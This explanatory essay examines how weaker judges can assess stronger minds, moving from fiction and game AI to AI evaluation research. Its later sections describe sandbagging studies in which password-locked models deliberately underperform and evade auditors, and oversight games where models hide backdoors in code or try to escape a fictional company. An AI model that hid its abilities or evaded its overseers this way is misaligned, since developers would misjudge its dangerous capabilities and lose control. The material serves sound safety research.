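Campbell bought "In Hiding" at once, so he evidently thought some stories about superhuman characters could be written. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls his verdict on Vinge's story silly. It argues that writers described space travel long before anyone had done it, and can also work out what a superhuman would perceive and do. It cites Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, about people who need less sleep, as one example. Giving up eight hours of sleep a night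 would add 50% more waking time, a large advantage, but one an author can easily imagine. The objection is right about modest improvements like this, and Vinge's Law doesn't rule them out.

The essay also says that Charlie Gordon, the hero of "Flowers for Algernon", reaches the highest level of existing human abilities without gaining godlike powers. Even so, his author showed very little of him at that level.

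### Charlie Gordon's progress reports

*Flowers for Algernon* (Keyes, 1959) consists of the reports that Charlie, a janitor with an IQ of 68, writes between 5 March and 28 July. He volunteers for an operation meant to triple his intelligence. A mouse called Algernon has already had the operation and beats him at solving mazes.

Charlie's spelling and punctuation show his progress. He begins with "progris riport 1". On 16 April he learns about the comma and puts one after every few words. The next day he scatters every punctuation mark he knows across the page. By 18 April he has read a grammar book overnight and punctuates almost perfectly. His understanding of people improves too. In March he is pleased when the men at the factory talk about pulling "a Charlie Gordon", but on 20 April he realises that they have been making fun of him. Readers understood the joke weeks earlier, so they can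 see how much he has learned.

Keyes could write all this realistically because he was more intelligent than Charlie at every stage so far. He then skips the two weeks in which Charlie overtakes both his doctors. Charlie writes nothing between 30 April and 15 May, and explains afterwards that he was too busy thinking and reading. In late April his teacher admires how fast he reads. By mid-May Charlie is shocked that one doctor knows no ancient languages except Latin, Greek and Hebrew, and that the other can't read Hindustani or Chinese.

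In "Flowers for Algernon", Charlie is a genius for about three of the nearly 21 weeks his reports cover, and Keyes gives him good reasons to show little of his intelligence. A doctor keeps reminding him to write simply, and Charlie puts his research notes in a separate folder. On 4 June he sends off a scientific paper with formulas and a mathematical appendix, but readers see only the covering letter. The next day he sums up his discovery in a sentence: the more an operation raises someone's intelligence, the faster that intelligence will deteriorate. Anyone could have suggested this idea, so Charlie's brilliance must lie in his proof of it, which Keyes didn't have to write.

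Readers can also estimate Charlie's peak from his decline, but only roughly. On 22 June he can't understand parts of his own paper, and the next day he can no longer read German. In July he starts dropping apostrophes, then his spelling gets worse, and by the last report he is writing "pepul" for "people" again. His confusion shows that he has lost a lot, but most people of average intelligence couldn't follow a technical paper on brain surgery either, so it doesn't show how far above them he had been.

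In "Flowers for Algernon", Charlie's remarks in May about equations and a concerto that Keyes apparently invented are no better evidence of intelligence than Greco's monologue in "Understand". Charlie's paper predicting that he will lose his intelligence is better evidence, because events bear it out. Algernon dies within days of the paper, a dissection confirms what Charlie expected, and Charlie's own mind then fails. But the mouse had been getting worse for nearly two weeks, so a pessimistic guess would also have come true.

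Readers probably accept Charlie's genius mainly because they have watched him improve for weeks and assume that he kept improving. Keyes needed to write only the part of that improvement in which Charlie was still less intelligent than Keyes himself.

### "Good" AI and "fun" AI

Game designers can face the opposite problem, because a program may really be stronger than the player. Tuts+'s *Making AI Fun* describes a computer opponent that always went for high-scoring moves and ignored defence. It was a poor player, but it crushed beginners, who then lost interest. After several revisions failed to help, the developers made it choose moves at random. Some people still lost, but far more kept playing, and the developers brought back the serious opponent at higher levels.

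In the summary of a talk he gave in 2008, Johnson distinguished between "good" AI, which is the player's opponent, and "fun" AI, which is an extension of the game's design. A good AI tries to win. Kartones Blog's *Good AI, but always Fun AI* explains that it may play too well for some people to beat, whereas a fun AI will lose to anyone who is skilled or picks an easy level. Chess programs are normally good AI, and the enemies in most shooting games are fun AI.

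Designer Notes' *Playing to Lose*, which introduces a recording of the talk, places Civilization between these extremes. Johnson gave his reasons in *AI and Designers Discussion*, a later exchange with other developers. He argued that when the computer and the player have the same options, the game should still be a challenge once the player has mastered it, which requires a good AI. But people who play to win will betray an ally whenever it suits them, and he was "painfully aware" that he didn't want the computer to do the same. So Civilization's program receives bonuses because it plays worse than a skilled person, and it also passes up betrayals that might help it win.

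Tara Teich, who programmed opponents for real-time strategy games, told Johnson that she always made them as strong as she could, then weakened them for the easier levels. This is simple to do, but players may notice. Alex Hutchinson, another developer in the discussion, wanted an enemy soldier whom the player has outflanked to look shocked and then be easy to shoot. The shock gives the soldier an understandable reason to lose. If the soldier stood still for no reason, the shot would be just as easy but not satisfying.

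### Weakening a chess program

Chess programmers have to make a program's mistakes look understandable through the moves alone. They can make the program search less, make it blunder on purpose, or train it to play like people. Any of these could lower the program's rating to, say, 1500, but the games would look quite different from one method to another.

A chess program that considers only its own move, the reply and its next move will find every forced checkmate in two moves, however strange the position, but it can't detect a mate in three. People don't have such a sharp cut-off. A club player overlooks some mates in two and finds some much longer ones because the pattern is familiar. The program therefore seems both alert and foolish, because it always avoids the simplest traps but falls into slightly deeper ones.

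Inserted blunders look even stranger. Suppose a strong program plays a random move 5% of the time and its best move otherwise. In a game of 40 moves, it will make two random moves on average, and the rest will be better than a grandmaster's. In about 13% of games (0.95^40), it will make no random moves, and a weak opponent will have almost no chance. A program that gives away a rook, worth about five pawns, once in 40 moves loses as much in total as a player whose every move is an eighth of a pawn worse than the best. But that player looks mediocre throughout, while the program looks like a master who suddenly made one terrible move.

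Maia, a chess program introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, takes the third approach. Its developers trained nine versions, each on Lichess games between people at one rating level, from 1100 to 1900. Each version learned to predict the move a person at that level would play, and it plays that move without searching ahead. The best versions matched just over half of people's moves, more than any version of Leela or Stockfish. Limiting Stockfish's search did not make its moves resemble those of weaker players in the same way.

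Maia's mistakes look natural because people make them. But a program that imitates people by always playing their most popular move can play better than they do, as Zhang and colleagues showed. To match their strength, it also has to choose their less popular moves about as often as they do.

Maia also differs from the other two in capability. Stockfish with inserted blunders could play at full strength if somebody changed a setting. A version of Maia trained on players rated 1100 is the most convincing imitation of a weak player, but it really is weak, and no setting would make it play like a grandmaster.

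### Winning by half a point

A strong player can look weak without making any mistakes. AlphaGo chose the moves that gave it the best chance of winning, regardless of the margin. In Go, the smallest winning margin is usually half a point, because the second player gets extra points that include a half to prevent ties. If one move gives a 90% chance of winning by 20 points and another gives a 99% chance of winning by half a point, a program like AlphaGo plays the second, giving up 19½ points for a safer win.

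AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in the first game of their May 2017 match, and it won the other two games as well. AlphaGo was designed to maximize its chance of winning, not its score, so the narrow margin was poor evidence that the players were almost equal. A judge needs to know what a player is trying to do to interpret the margin.

Elo ratings ignore the margin of victory, so a narrow win doesn't distort them, but a deliberate loss does. In *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (2016), Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues point out that an adult playing tic-tac-toe with a child may choose to draw or lose to keep the child interested. If the child wins five games out of ten, the Elo formula will rate them as equals. Isaksen and colleagues imagine a superintelligence doing the same with people, aiming to entertain them instead of winning.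 A person who played only against such an opponent could never learn how strong it was.

If the judge can rule out luck and outside help, a performance shows the least an agent can do, but never the most. A candidate who factors 8,051 on demand can factor numbers of that size, but one who says "I don't know" may be either unable or unwilling to do it.

Some failures reveal hidden ability. On a test with 20 yes-or-no questions, someone who guesses every answer will get about ten right. The chance of getting all 20 wrong by guessing is 1 in 1,048,576, so a candidate who gets them all wrong almost certainly either knows the answers and is avoiding them or has been thoroughly misinformed. But a guesser would also score about ten, so the judge can't work out from a score of ten what the candidate is holding back.

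### Looking for models that hold back

This limit matters to AI developers because they test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, it could seem safer than it is.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could catch models that hide their abilities in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained two of five models to do worse on certain tests unless the question included a password. The rules required those two to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password, which proved that they still had the ability. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming, without knowing how many of the five were.

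In the first phase, the judges could read the models' answers, try different instructions and use tools that examine a model's internal activity. After up to 160 person-hours of work, they classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. This shows that they had no reliable method, though it doesn't prove they were worse than guessing, since tossing a coin for each model would give a result this bad or worse 19% of the time. They had done better in a practice round with simpler models, but had also missed one of the two underperforming models there.

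Using tools to examine the models' internal activity was more useful than reading their answers, and the tools correctly pointed to one of the underperforming models. But they also gave false alarms, and the judges found it hard to know when to trust their results.

Training the models helped most. In the second phase, the judges had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct answers to the test's questions. They caught the underperforming model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperforming models to full strength, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. A model that improved may therefore have been pretending before, or may only then have understood the question.

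Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using this training to remove underperformance before a test, even though it doesn't reliably detect underperformance. Removing it is more useful to a developer worried about dangerous abilities, because knowing that a model can do something dangerous matters more than knowing whether it had been hiding the ability.

The experiment was small, with ten models across both rounds and one team of judges. Every test had clear right answers, and models locked with a password may be easier to restore than a model that holds back for reasons of its own. The method also requires correct answers, which the judges got from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. A judge testing the strongest model in existence would need another source, and for some tasks no person could supply even one correct answer.

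## How far above itself a judge can see

Even a mind that doesn't hide its strength may be too far above its judge to measure. Conan Doyle had a version of this problem when he gave Sherlock Holmes a cleverer brother, Mycroft. In "The Greek Interpreter", the brothers sit in the window of a club and trade deductions about a man in the street. Sherlock says the man has a child, and Mycroft corrects him: "Children, my dear boy, children."

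Most readers couldn't have made either deduction, but they can tell who corrected whom, so they accept that Mycroft is the cleverer brother. Conan Doyle wrote both brothers' lines, and a duller Mycroft given the same line would have seemed just as clever. A judge comparing two real minds has to rank them without an author's help.

### The level above

In his essay *The Level Above Mine*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes lending his friend Mike Li a probability textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Li said Jaynes seemed like a thousand-year-old vampire; in fantasy, vampires grow more powerful with age. Yudkowsky asked whether Li got the same sense from him, and Li awkwardly shook his head. Another friend, asked to name someone with substantially more native intelligence than Yudkowsky, chose the mathematician John Conway.

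Yudkowsky's general rule is that "you can't discriminate between levels too far above your own". As an example, he recalls someone earnestly telling him that he was really bright and ought to go to college. He suggests that people more than about one standard deviation above the judge may become hard to tell apart, but calls that figure a wild guess.

IQ tests usually have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the guess were right, a judge of average intelligence couldn't distinguish someone with an IQ of 120 from someone with an IQ of 160. About one person in six would look equally brilliant to that judge.

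The essay's stories don't test the rule. Yudkowsky assumes the rule is true when he credits Li for sensing how formidable Jaynes was. Nobody measured how far Jaynes or Conway was above either friend. Li was also comparing a man he knew with a finished book, and Yudkowsky points out that a book shows only its author's best side.

It is easier to sense that somebody is better than to sense how much better. Similarly, a few straight losses in a game can show that an opponent is stronger, but they are weak evidence of how much stronger.

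### Fifty people on video

*Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologist Christoph Heine and three colleagues on how well people judge one another's intelligence. In Germany, 198 people watched 50 one-minute videos of people who had taken intelligence tests. The people on screen read a weather report aloud, explained the word "symmetry", or did other short tasks. The judges rated each person's intelligence on a five-point scale and took the same tests themselves.

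More intelligent judges gave ratings that followed the test scores more closely. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a forum summary, puts the correlation between a judge's intelligence and accuracy at about 0.21. Squared, that means differences in intelligence account for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Skill at recognising emotions mattered about as much.

The accurate judges relied on how clearly people spoke, their vocabulary, and the content of what they said. These are useful clues in an honest one-minute video, but an actor can speak clearly, a scriptwriter can supply the content, and a novelist can give a character both.

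The experiment suggests that brighter people are slightly better judges, from which RiotIQ concludes that "it takes one to know one", but it doesn't show whether anyone can rank people far above themselves. Each judge's accuracy was measured across all 50 people, including those less intelligent than the judge. If the people on screen resembled the general population, a judge one standard deviation above average would have been more intelligent than about 42 of them, and the chance that the videos included anyone at least three standard deviations above average would have been only about 7%.

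The rating scale is another obstacle, because a judge who gives five points to someone with an IQ of 130 has no higher mark for someone with an IQ of 160. To test Yudkowsky's rule, researchers would need to look only at people who scored higher than the judge and see whether the judge ranked them less accurately as the gap in scores grew.

### Moves that look odd from below

A weaker judge might not be able to tell higher skill levels apart because it can't see the reasons for a stronger agent's choices. A beginner may be as puzzled by a move that requires looking five turns ahead as by one that requires looking ten turns ahead.

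In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 314 beginners recordings of other beginners playing board games, mostly unfamiliar variations on tic-tac-toe. They paused each recording and asked where the player should move next. The answers resembled the choices of a simple program that looks one move ahead, checking whether a move helps to complete its own line or block the opponent's. They were less like the choices of a program that searches about five moves deep, which often favoured strong moves that beginners found counter-intuitive.

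If moves get steadily odder as players get stronger, a weak judge could use that oddness to tell strong players apart. Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, found evidence of this in Go. They built a program that uses players' moves to sort them into 11 strength groups, from 3–5 kyu (the weakest) to 9 dan. Given games from players in one group, it identified the right group 80% of the time with ten games and 92% with 20. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

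The program uses three kinds of information about each move:

- a score from an earlier program, which had learned to distinguish stronger players' moves from weaker players' moves
- how likely players at each of ten levels would be to choose the move
- how much the move cost the player, according to a very strong Go program

The cost of the moves made almost no difference, and the program did just as well on ten games without it. When Kuboki and colleagues removed the likelihoods instead, accuracy fell from 80% to 73%.

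Surprisingly, a model that imitated 1-dan players was better at separating 8-dan players from 9-dan players than a model that imitated 7-dan players. The 7-dan model was little use because it assigned similar likelihoods to both groups' moves, while the 9-dan players chose moves that a 1-dan player would be even less likely to make. So a weak player's expectations can contain information about the distance between two much stronger players.

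Random moves are odd too, so oddness alone doesn't indicate strength. The estimator can connect unusual moves with strength because it learned from 55,000 games between players whose ranks were known. The highest rank it can assign is 9 dan, so it couldn't have measured how far AlphaGo was above the best amateurs.

The 80% and 92% figures come from games by different players in the same group, which averages out their personal styles. With 15 games from a single player, the program was right only 63% of the time, compared with 89% for 15 games by different players. It was still within one group of the right answer 97% of the time. A reader sees far fewer of a fictional genius's decisions, and has no collection of decisions by real geniuses to compare them with.

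### Ranking models that all give the right answer

AI developers still have to rank stronger agents after a test becomes too easy. If several models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores can't separate them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) investigated whether the models could be separated by how they worked out their answers.

The researchers selected questions that the three best models from one half-year had all answered correctly. They then tried to predict how well models released in the next half-year would do on harder questions, using those newer models' correct solutions to the selected questions. The most accurate method had a language model compare two solutions at a time. The researchers set the scale using older models whose abilities they already knew.

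Across 16 newer models, the typical error was about 0.5 units of ability, compared with about 1.2 from assuming that each was as good as the average older model. Having the judge score solutions one at a time was not clearly better than that assumption. Comparing two solutions may reveal differences that a judge misses when scoring them separately.

The error did not grow as the newer models moved further ahead of the best older one. This is good evidence that levels above the scale can remain distinguishable, at least over six months of AI progress.

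The method failed badly when the newer models were a different kind of mind. In early 2025, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five of these models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, while their typical error for three ordinary models from the same period was about 0.5. Removing the reasoning from the solutions seemed to reduce the underestimate but did not eliminate it.

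The method was most reliable for coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the simple assumption in four of the ten half-years tested. A judge can apparently extend a familiar scale upwards, but may misjudge an agent that is better in an unfamiliar way.

### Overseeing a stronger opponent

Ranking is harder if the stronger agent is trying to deceive the judge. Scalable oversight, which aims to let weaker people or AI models supervise stronger systems reliably, has to deal with this situation. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* to estimate how oversight's success depends on the difference in ability.

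In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to expel a secret killer, who removes one of them each night. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it. The program must still pass its ordinary tests but produce a wrong result on an input the attacker chooses. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while another AI tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens and decides whether the escape succeeded.

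Engels and colleagues gave every model one Elo rating as an overseer in each game and another as the overseer's opponent. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This let them estimate how much skill in each role rises with general ability. They then calculated an overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points above it in general ability:

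| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Expel the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice the hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the most promising, with an estimated success rate of 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time. Listening to the arguments therefore adds only an estimated 1.7 percentage points.

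The size of the gap matters more in some games than in others. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra general ability than inspectors did, because more capable models were more likely to produce a fault that worked, not because they hid their faults better. In Mafia, villagers gained more than killers. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved with general ability while their opponents stayed at about the same level. The low figure for Wargames therefore probably reflects how hard it is to prevent an escape in that game more than how far the escaping AI was above its overseer.

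### A chain of overseers

The percentages in the table are not results of matches between models 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues calculated them from straight lines fitted to the results, and allowed the overseer to use a chain of intermediate models. The overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so

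chance of overall success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of success at one step.

Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in some game against an equally able opponent, and each side's skill at the game rises point for point with its general ability. Against an opponent 400 points more able, the overseer has no advantage left and succeeds 50% of the time. If it instead checks a model 200 points more able than itself, and that model checks the opponent, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Splitting the gap into four equal steps lowers the figure to 52%, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

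A chain can't help an overseer that has no advantage at equal ability. In the same example without that advantage, one step across the whole gap succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%. Engels and colleagues tried up to 20 steps for each game and reported the best result.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a model that passes its check can be trusted to check the next one. If all the models have the same blind spot, both assumptions may be wrong. The deception was also role-play that the researchers requested, and Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure what people like rather than what models can do.

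The percentages also rely on skill rising in a straight line with general ability. Engels and colleagues showed that it doesn't always, using a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who can stop at 1, 6, 11 and 16 is certain to win. Once models had discovered this strategy, greater general ability no longer helped them. If a real oversight task had a similar perfect strategy, a superintelligence couldn't beat a judge who knew it.

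### Small judges with the answers in front of them

Other recent studies seem much more encouraging about weak judges. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether 16 small language models could tell if answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best judge, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was right 89.55% of the time. One with only 4 billion was less than two percentage points behind.

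But every judge was given the correct answer, and sometimes a full worked solution too. Its main task was to compare the answer it was judging with the correct one, which is much easier than assessing an answer to a question it can't solve. Laddha and colleagues describe judging without a reference answer as a separate, harder task and leave it for future work.

The judges' accuracy figures also mean more when compared with the score a judge would get by calling every answer correct. On one set of school mathematics problems, the two models being judged solved about 95% and 82%, so such a judge would have been right about 89% of the time. The top judges scored between 92% and 97% on mathematics, which is better, but less impressive than it looks without that comparison.

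*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) measured how much a reference answer helps a judge on JudgeBench. The judge must choose the better of two answers to a difficult question, so guessing would score about 50%. A small judge scored 66.6% without a reference answer and 88.0% with one. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, scored 94.7%, so the reference answer closed about three-quarters of the gap between them.

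Reference answers were less useful when a question had more than one good answer. On a test of following precise instructions, judging against a reference was 28% accurate, compared with 50% for judging with a checklist.

A judge who has a reference answer isn't assessing a stronger agent unaided, because somebody had to supply that answer. If only the stronger agent can solve the problem, there may be no reference to compare its answer with. The judge can still assess the answer without one if it is easy to check, as a factorisation is.

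A judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that this made judges much better at spotting wrong answers when they knew the right one. But a judge that was confident in its own wrong answer could reject a correct one. The method therefore helps least when the agent is better than the judge.

Judges don't always follow a reference they are given, either. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade against them. The judges often ignored the replacements and relied on what they already believed. This tendency protects a knowledgeable judge from a wrong reference, but it may also lead an ignorant judge to reject a correct one.

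### Judges that needed more information

The best evidence that a weaker model can judge well without a reference answer comes from a different task, using a written policy to decide whether people's requests to a chatbot are safe. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models this task and compared their verdicts with those of human experts.

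Some requests used slang or referred to events that happened after most of the models were trained. When Alloula and colleagues explained the slang and events, the judges improved by about 10% on average on a combined measure of missed dangers and false alarms. Some of the less powerful models then came close to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These weaker models had mainly lacked information, which someone else could easily supply.

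This doesn't show that a weak judge can follow a stronger agent's reasoning, because ordinary people wrote the requests and the hard part was understanding the words and applying the policy. The judges also had trouble with the policy, and tended to apply their own standard of safety when the two conflicted.

Small models also have more trouble with complicated judging tasks. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with up to 32 billion parameters struggled even to keep their verdicts in the required format when the instructions and material were complex.

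### How debate could help

Debate is meant to let a weak judge get useful help from agents it can't assess on its own. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may not have to find them. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can't add up such a long list. The judge asks each debater for the sum of the first half and the sum of the second half. If their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about and splits it the same way. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge can settle the argument by looking it up.

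This works because the problem divides into parts that the judge can check. The merits of a battle plan or a legal argument don't divide as neatly. If the judge still can't evaluate the final disagreement, they are in the same position as Goldman's novice, who has to choose between two experts without understanding their claims.

Weak judges may become less accurate when they discuss a case among themselves, which is different from a debate between stronger agents. Laddha and colleagues had three small models give verdicts, criticise one another and then revise their verdicts. One model, Qwen3-4B, was right 87.81% of the time alone and 87.04% after debating with copies of itself. In every other debate too, the group did no better than its best member working alone. The researchers suggest that a confident judge with the wrong verdict could persuade one that had been right.

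Voting without discussion hardly helped. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes.

### Confirmation bias

People also have trouble using a stronger agent's help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions about medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants answered alone, discussed the question with a language model, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right.

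People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model. The model's first answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting those answers than by trying to judge them.

Recchia and colleagues showed half of the participants arguments for both answers before the conversation, as in a very short debate. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, but they seem to have made people less willing to follow the model in general, without making them much better at recognising when to follow it.

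Some participants did catch the model's mistakes. In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer although the model's first answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced together the answer from what it said, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer this time.

In a second experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and checked them online. Half also received the model's advice on how to do the research, but the advice gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. People who expect an answer to be right may show confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports it or giving that evidence too much weight.

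An earlier experiment had more hopeful results. People working with a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for some of this success. People may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions. If the person defers to the model on the rest, the pair will be right 80% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75). The person has improved on the model without judging any of its reasoning. With a better model that is right 95% of the time, the pair will be right 96% of the time, so the person adds one percentage point. The person adds nothing once the model knows everything the person knows.
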